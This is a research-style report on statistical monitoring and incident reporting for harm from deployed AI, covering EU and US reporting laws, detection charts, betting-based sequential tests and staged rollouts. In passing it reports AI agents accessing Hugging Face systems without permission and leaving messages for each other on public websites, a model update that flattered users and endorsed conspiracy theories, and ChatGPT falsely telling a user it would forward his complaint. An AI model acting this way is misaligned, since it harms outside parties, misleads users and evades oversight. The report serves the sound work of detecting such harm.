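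In July 2026 the European Union changed the start dates of its rules for high-risk AI systems. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for uses such as employment, education and policing now start in December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

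That list of postponed rules does not include Article 73, but it does include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. Hennis therefore treats the duty as not yet active. The European Commission consulted on guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline in summer 2026.

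The reporting duty for general-purpose models is already active, and these reports go to the Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also puts the office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and that the office will receive serious incident reports. This could bring more reports on chatbots together. Other reports still go to national authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish them.

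The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California's 15-day reporting deadline with New York's 72-hour deadline. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026) dates New York's amendment of its law to March 27, 2026, before the law took effect. The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Every three months, large developers must also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that "large" now means annual revenue above $500 million, as in California.

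According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, New York law requires each report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A monitor needs the date to sort reports into cohorts. The list does not include the amount of use, which the office needs to calculate a rate. Members of the public can also submit reports, which would let users report incidents to New York without going through the company.

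All these deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident or determines that one has occurred, so they shorten only the last part of the reporting delay. If a company learns from a family's lawsuit, eight months after a death, that its chatbot was involved, a report ten days later is on time, even though the total delay is more than eight months. If someone other than the developer operates a high-risk system in the EU, that operator first has to notice the incident and inform the developer.

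The American laws are also too narrow to show an ordinary rise in harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as covering only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, at a handful of companies. If a new model doubled the number of individual injuries, the number of reports would probably not change.

### How long two disclosures took in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, in which AI agents acted on outside systems without permission, show how long information can take to come out. In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the other incident, agents left messages for one another on several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki. The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack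 on Hugging Face* (2026). The dates for the wiki incident come from Hennis, who cites Reuters for how long OpenAI had known.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face; detailed reports on August 26 |
| German wiki and other sites | Weeks before September 5 | Weeks before September 5 | September 5 |

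Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's logs had recorded the agents' actions, but it took seven to nine days for anyone to connect them to the attack. The detailed reports followed about six and a half weeks after the attack.

In the wiki incident, most of the known delay came after OpenAI had discovered what happened. OpenAI said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by models, and that it needed to disclose more itself. Hennis argues that the EU's rules would not have required a report either, since messages on a dormant wiki hardly amount to serious harm. If his interpretation, which is not a regulator's decision, is right, a monitor who relied on mandatory reports would not have heard about this incident, although similar behaviour on a more important system could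 have been serious.

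## Alarms for sudden rises in AI harm

An alarm based on news reports of self-driving incidents could take about two years to detect a doubling of harm. This estimate is original to this report and applies the first-order rule for cumulative charts to the 75 incidents that Abraham and colleagues found over 128 months, an average of 0.586 a month.

If harm rises by a factor *r*, each month of data adds an average of 0.586 × (*r* ln *r* − *r* + 1) to the evidence. A monitor who accepts one false alarm every 240 months (20 years) needs total evidence of about ln 240 = 5.48. The last column of the table allows for late reports, using the delay distribution fitted to the same incidents.

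| Rise in harm | Detection time without delay | Incidents in that time | Detection time with late reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 24 months | 28 | 28 months |
| Fivefold | 2.3 months | 7 | 3.7 months |
| Tenfold | 0.7 months | 4 | 1.4 months |

Late reports add less than the mean delay of 170 days, because half of them arrive within 17 days.

The calculation assumes that the monitor knows the delays, that incidents are independent, and that the normal rate stayed constant for more than ten years. The last assumption is doubtful, since the number of self-driving cars grew. However, the counts look like Poisson counts, since 57% of months had no incident and the Poisson distribution predicts 56%. The first-order rule also overestimates the detection time for small rises. An exact calculation for a chart that updates after every incident gives 13 months for a doubling and still about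 three weeks for a tenfold rise.

Public data of this kind can therefore reveal a very large rise in time to act on it, but not a doubling. Even for the tenfold rise, the chart adds little, because anyone who follows the news would notice four incidents in three weeks.

A developer may receive far more reports. With a hundred times as many, or 59 a month, the exact calculation shows that detecting a doubling takes ten days if reports arrive immediately, and more than three weeks with the delays above. At that scale most of the wait comes from the delay, so a faster signal helps more than a better chart.

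### Tests that allow a check after every report

Developers can check their data every hour, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. Applying an ordinary 5% significance test ten times as data accumulate gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this increase, and a recent family of them is based on betting.

The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, the stake cannot grow on average, whatever happened before. The running value of the stake is called an *e-process*. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. With *α* = 5%, the monitor can raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% no matter how often anyone checks.

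The likelihood ratio from the worked example works as such a bet. For a week with *y* serious outcomes, the stake is multiplied by 2^*y* × e^(−10). If *y* has a Poisson distribution with mean *μ*, this factor averages e^(*μ*−10), which is at most 1 whenever *μ* is 10 or less. The monitor therefore needs only an upper limit on the normal rate, which is useful for an AI system with a short history.

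Setting the assumed baseline too high slows detection. Suppose the true baseline is 8 and doubles to 16. A chart set to a baseline of 10 accumulates evidence at an average of 1.1 a week, compared with 3.1 for a chart set to the correct baseline.

Like the standard vaccine-safety test, an e-process that starts on the first day is slow to detect a danger that appears later. An *e-detector* solves this by placing a new bet with a stake of 1 every week and adding up the value of all the bets. While nothing has changed, each bet is worth at most 1 on average, so the average total after *t* weeks is at most *t*. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1,040, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,040 weeks, or 20 years. With the likelihood ratios above, this e-detector is the Shiryaev–Roberts chart. The same argument covers many other bets, including ones that do not require a full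 model of the data.

The guarantee has the same limits as the one for the vaccine-safety tests. It accounts for late reports if the expected count is adjusted for them, but it does not account for faster reporting, overdispersion or outcomes that later prove false.

### Sequential tests on user reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, apply sequential tests to reports from people who believe a system has harmed them. They aim to find groups that suffer more harm than others, such as applicants of a certain age and sex whom a lending algorithm rejects too often.

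The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. It flags the group if the first share exceeds the second by more than a chosen factor *β*. This requires knowing who uses the system, but not how many users suffered harm.

Reports alone cannot show whether a group suffers more harm or reports harm more readily. The framework therefore assumes that the number of reports per actual harm is at most *b* times as high in the group as in the whole population. If the group accounts for *β* times its expected share of reports, its risk is then at least *β*/*b* times the average. For example, if *β* is 1.75 and *b* is at most 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The monitor has to justify *b* from other evidence.

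The betting version of the test multiplies the stake by

1 + *λ*(*x* − *βm*)

after each report, where *m* is the group's share of users and *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, *λ*, lies between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it automatically using earlier reports.

For example, suppose a group makes up 10% of users, *β* = 2 and *λ* = 1. A report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, the average factor is exactly 1. If the share is 40%, the stake grows by about 10% per report and reaches ten times its starting value after about 23 reports. Flagging the group at that point limits the chance of ever flagging it wrongly to 10%. To keep the same limit across 29 groups, the stake has to grow 290-fold, which takes about 56 reports. Testing many groups takes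 relatively few extra reports because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS, the US database for suspected vaccine side effects, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. All versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table shows how many reports each version needed and the date in 2021 when it would have raised the alarm. "Approximate" means that the limit on false alarms holds only for large samples.

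| Test | *β* = 2 | *β* = 2.5 | *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate test of the group's share | 34 (February 22) | 49 (March 10) | 70 (March 30) |
| Exact test of the group's share | 69 (March 28) | 74 (March 31) | 111 (April 20) |
| Betting test | 61 (March 23) | 69 (March 28) | 80 (April 5) |

These are small numbers of reports, but the researchers chose to test for myocarditis because they already knew about the danger. They suggest that early case studies could have drawn attention to it at the time. A monitor searching through hundreds of possible side effects would have needed more reports.

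The second, harder experiment used 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders and simulated which of the rejected ones would complain. With 115 groups and *β* = 1.2, the betting test needed between 403 and 638 reports on average, depending on who complained. With *β* = 1.8, it needed between about 4,600 and 16,400. The approximate test was much faster but sometimes flagged the wrong groups. When applicants in poor financial health were the most likely to complain and *β* was 1.6, it stopped after 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average risk only 5% above normal.

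The framework cannot detect a sudden rise in harm that affects all groups equally, which is a serious gap. If a new model doubles the harm to everyone, each group's share of the reports stays the same. For the same reason, publicity that affects all groups equally does little to distort the test. The method also needs direct reports from users rather than a database of news stories, because at the rate self-driving incidents appear in the news, even 34 reports would take almost five years to arrive.

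### When the correct answer arrives late

For AI systems that make predictions, the correct answer often arrives late. A hospital may not learn for weeks whether a scan its software cleared was normal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. It distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects a single result, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for a decline over many cases. Only systemic oversight can use answers that arrive after days or weeks.

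Suppose that 100 patients a month have a bleed and the software normally misses 5% of the bleeds. Radiologists read the flagged scans the same day, but a missed bleed is discovered only after a month on average, perhaps when the patient returns. After an update, the software misses 10%. The table shows results from the first-order rule, set to give one false alarm in 20 years.

| What the hospital counts | Before | After | Detection time |
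|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds confirmed the same day | 95 a month | 90 a month | 41 months |
| Missed bleeds, discovered later | 5 a month | 10 a month | 2.8 months, plus 1 month of delay |

The immediate count is nearly useless because a fall of five is small compared with the normal variation of about ten. The late count is much more informative despite the delay.

Checking some cleared scans again on the same day would shorten the delay. A random 10% sample would find only a tenth of the misses early and reduce the mean delay by three days. Choosing scans that the software almost flagged would work better. If these contained half the misses, the mean delay would fall from a month to two weeks. But an update can cause the software to score obvious bleeds far below the threshold for flagging, so a small random sample is still necessary.

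In this example, the delay depends on whether the software made an error. Correctly flagged patients get an answer the same day, while those the software misses get one much later. More errors therefore lengthen the average delay, and a monitor who looks only at recent confirmed cases will think the software is more accurate than it is.

Doctors' responses can distort the answers in the other direction. If software predicts that a patient will deteriorate and treatment prevents it, the prediction looks like a false alarm, so better care can make the software appear to be getting worse. In 2024, Feng and colleagues proposed sequential tests for risk predictions that influence their own outcomes. Theirs is one of two such studies of deployed systems that Dai and colleagues cite.

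A sudden rise in harm can be easier to detect with software than with surgery, because an update affects every hospital using the same version at once and it makes sense to combine their data. Together, 100 hospitals would normally have 500 missed bleeds a month instead of the five at a single hospital, so a doubling would stand out as soon as the first few outcome reports arrived. As with any merged series, a problem at one hospital could still go unnoticed.

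### Faster signals in place of outcomes

A monitor who cannot wait for serious outcomes can count earlier, more frequent events, such as dangerous conversations, which a classifier can flag within seconds. Suppose the classifier flags 200 conversations a week, and 5% of them eventually lead to a serious outcome. The 200 flags then provide 20 times as much evidence of a doubling in the weekly rate as the ten outcomes would, without the delay.

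User complaints can also arrive quickly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in the third week of April 2025. Users complained online that the model flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update by April 29, about a week after its release and sooner than any alarm based on deaths or injuries could have gone off.

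The complaints worked because the problem affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. Complaints about a fault that harms a few people in private would not spread in the same way. Dai and colleagues therefore propose formal systems that collect and combine reports about one product and link certain patterns to a response, such as returning to the previous version. To their knowledge, no such system for AI is in mainstream use.

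In one of their examples, a hospital collects reports from staff who use software to write up conversations with patients, along with their corrections to its text. Each dangerous error that a doctor corrects is a near miss. The hospital might learn from these corrections that the software often gets the timing of medicines wrong, before any patient takes the wrong dose.

The complaint also has to reach someone. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a user who came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him it would pass the conversation on for review. Someone who believed this would not have looked for another way to complain. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety classifiers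 flag many of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The text therefore contained a usable signal, but this does not prove that OpenAI ran the classifiers during the conversations.

A classifier detects only the kinds of harm it was designed to find. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. No threshold on their flags could therefore have revealed a rise in that kind of harm.

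### How an update can break the link

An early signal is useful only while its relation to real harm stays the same. The next table continues the example of 200 flagged conversations and ten serious outcomes a week.

| Change | Flags per week | Eventual serious outcomes per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10 |
| Harm doubles and the classifier works as before | 400 | 20 |
| Harm doubles, but the new model's wording escapes the classifier half the time | 200 | 20 |
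| A new classifier flags twice as many conversations | 400 | 10 |

In the third row, harm doubles without triggering the alarm, and the fourth row shows a false alarm. Both changes are most likely at a release, when an alarm is most needed.

The number of harmful answers per flag depends on the model as well as the classifier. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. On these figures, the share of responses that broke the policies fell from 14% to about 1%. If the classifier responded to the user's distress rather than the model's answer, the number of flags would hardly change, and a monitor who kept using the old ratio of harmful answers to flags would overestimate the number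 of harmful answers about fourteenfold.

The number of cases OpenAI refers to the police is an even less reliable measure of danger. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives a typical figure of 15 to 30 a year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company claimed more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier quarterly rate.

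Users are very unlikely to have become that much more dangerous. After a mass shooting in February 2026, OpenAI said it had strengthened its procedures and would now refer the suspected attacker's account, which it had previously decided not to do. A lower threshold for referral probably explains much of the increase, but the company published no breakdown showing how much.

The same announcement promised new measures against conversations that fixate on violence, including automated ways to intervene earlier. If ChatGPT ended such a conversation after ten messages instead of a hundred, the classifier would have fewer messages to flag, so the count of flagged messages would fall even if just as many users were planning violence. A count of users with at least one flag would be less affected.

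A developer can partly check the link by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations, and the same classifier on conversations from both models. These comparisons separate a change in detection from a change in behaviour, but the developer must follow up the people involved to learn how many flagged conversations lead to real harm. If a share *q* of these people normally suffers harm, detecting a doubling with a margin of three standard errors requires following up about 9/*q* people. That is 180 people if *q* is 5%, but 90,000 if it is one in 10,000. For rare harm, the developer may therefore be unable to confirm the link for one version before the next replaces it.

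### From a flag to a decision

Human reviewers can dismiss many false flags, but a monitor that counts only reviewed cases can miss a surge. Suppose reviewers can handle 220 conversations a week and the classifier flags 200. If the flags double to 400, completed reviews rise by only 10%. After four weeks, 720 conversations are waiting, and a new one waits more than three weeks for review. The monitor should therefore count flags by the date of the conversation and treat the queue's length as a separate warning.

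OpenAI sends conversations in which it detects plans to harm others to a small team that can take action, according to Al-Sibai in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. A backlog is plausible with a small team, but the best-documented delay came from a decision by the company's leaders that more reviewers would not have changed. Mint reports that before the 2026 shooting, employees had read the user's descriptions of gun violence and wanted to alert the police. The leaders decided against it, and the attack followed months later.

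OpenAI's investigators wanted a lower threshold for referring users to the police, which would have meant far more referrals, while the legal team gave more weight to privacy. The company pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family. One teenager had used ChatGPT for hours to act out a shooting at his own school. OpenAI did not refer him, and he has not committed any violence that its employees know of. With a lower threshold, OpenAI would have referred both the later suspect and this teenager.

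### Model releases as known change points

Epidemiologists rarely know in advance when a disease may become more dangerous, but AI developers know the date of every release. This gives them a short list of likely change points, so they can start a new test at each release instead of searching all possible dates.

Public reports can point to a link between a model version and harm. According to Digital Trends, the Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting in 2025 to long conversations with ChatGPT. Several of these cases involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI later retired, and some involved other models. The reports do not establish that the chatbot caused the deaths. To show that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models, one would also need to know how many similar conversations people had with each model.

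Developers can do better by giving the new version to a random subset of users first. Both versions then have the same reporting delays and news coverage, and similar users. The test on user reports works for this comparison if the users of the new version are treated as a group. Suppose the old version causes 59 serious reports a month and the new one is twice as dangerous. The table shows roughly how long a betting test would take to raise an alarm, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per release and assuming no reporting delay.

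| Share of users with the new version | Reports needed | Time | Extra serious outcomes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 1.5 months | 9 |
| 50% | 53 | 0.6 months | 18 |

The smaller trial takes longer but causes only half as much harm. In both trials, the developer learns of the danger before everyone has the new version.

Release dates are less helpful to outsiders, who may not know when a system changed. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI released the April 2025 update quietly, and a developer can also change instructions or filters without announcing a new model. Harm may also build up slowly. Brooks's conversations lasted nearly a month, so a test that ended two weeks after a release could have missed such a case. A focused test after a known release should therefore be run alongside the continuous chart, not in place of it.

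### Copies that fail together

Most methods from epidemiology treat serious outcomes as independent once the severity rate is fixed. One patient's death during surgery usually gives little information about whether the next patient will die. But all copies of an AI model share the same faults, and a single harmful prompt that circulates online can affect hundreds of conversations in a day.

Clusters make each outcome less informative. If self-driving incidents always came in groups of five with a common cause, the 75 incidents would amount to 15 independent events. The first-order estimate of the time needed to detect a doubling would rise from two years to ten. If the monitor did not account for clustering, a single group of five would look like strong evidence of a lasting rise.

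E-processes do not remove this problem. The betting test allows reports to depend on one another only if the chance that the next report comes from a given group stays below the limit, regardless of the earlier reports. A viral post that prompts many members of the same group to complain breaks this condition.

The best response is to count separate causes instead of victims when the cause is clear. Ten injuries from the same harmful prompt then count as one event, and a separate measure records its size. But grouping reports takes time, and analysts may disagree about which belong together.

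Shared faults can also be much easier to detect, because a faulty update can raise harm tenfold everywhere on the same day rather than gradually doubling it at a few hospitals. The developer can often withdraw the update everywhere just as quickly, but not when the model runs on computers the developer does not control.

### Growing use and changing publicity

Use of AI systems can grow much faster than the number of patients at a hospital. When outcomes arrive late, this growth makes harm per use look too low, as happens in a growing epidemic. If use doubles every six months and every serious outcome arrives after 170 days, dividing this month's reports by this month's use gives about half the true rate. After growth stops, the ratio nearly doubles even if the true rate stays the same.

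Comparing the number of reports from each cohort with the number expected for that cohort solves this. A developer has the daily usage figures needed to do so, and rapid growth even helps by providing more data. Outsiders have only occasional figures, such as Digital Trends' report that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users.

The right measure of use is less obvious for AI than for vaccines, where one dose is much like another. The deaths that the Wall Street Journal examined followed long conversations. If the number of conversations stays the same but the share of very long ones doubles, harm per conversation may rise without any change in the model. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit posts in which mentions of therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The total number of users would not show such a change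 in use.

This kind of rise still justifies an alarm, because people suffer more harm. But the remedy may be to limit long conversations rather than return to an older model. Separate baselines for short and long conversations would help distinguish the two explanations.

Publicity affects reports of harm more than it affects use of the AI. The families of victims of the 2026 shooting filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Mint. A monitor who counted lawsuits would record seven harms from a single attack. News of a lawsuit may also prompt other families to report deaths. Sorting reports by the date of harm prevents old deaths from being counted as new, but it cannot correct for a rise in the share of recent deaths that are reported. A comparison of two versions in use at the same time is less affected by publicity, unless the news coverage names one of them.

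### Harm that has never happened before

None of these charts can warn of an unprecedented catastrophe, because there is no earlier rate to compare against. A short record without such an event is only weak evidence that one is unlikely.

The simplest reply is to set the alarm threshold at one event. This fits the same statistical framework, because if a certain kind of disaster normally happens once a century, an alarm at its first occurrence will produce only one false alarm per century on average. A single event can also provide such strong evidence that waiting for a second makes little sense. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model causes such a disaster once a year on average, instead of once a century. If a disaster happens in the first year, that probability rises to 39%.

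Uber and Cruise each took their self-driving cars off the road after a single serious accident. Abraham and colleagues' framework similarly includes fixed safety rules for harms that involve critical infrastructure or vulnerable people, which would apply whatever phase the statistical model assigned.

An alarm triggered by disasters can't go off until the first one has happened. To prevent that disaster, the alarm must respond to an earlier event, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment or a user describing a planned attack. Users' threats cause far more false alarms than escapes do, because a threat in a conversation may be fiction, anger or a joke. Investigators can check an agent's actions in the logs, and a confirmed escape is a real failure even if it causes no damage.

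The number of users makes the second kind of trigger difficult. If a classifier wrongly flags one in a million of 900 million weekly users, it will produce 900 false alarms a week. If it also finds ten people who are planning violence, only about 1% of its flags will be correct. A single flag can justify an immediate human review, but not a police visit in every case.

For failures of the system itself, a single-event trigger can be much stricter. The developer can define in advance which events count, who has to confirm them and which functions to switch off while they are being confirmed. It may be reasonable to suspend an agent's internet access within the hour and restore it if the report turns out to be wrong. Choosing the events is hard because a trigger for a known type of failure will not respond to one that nobody has imagined.
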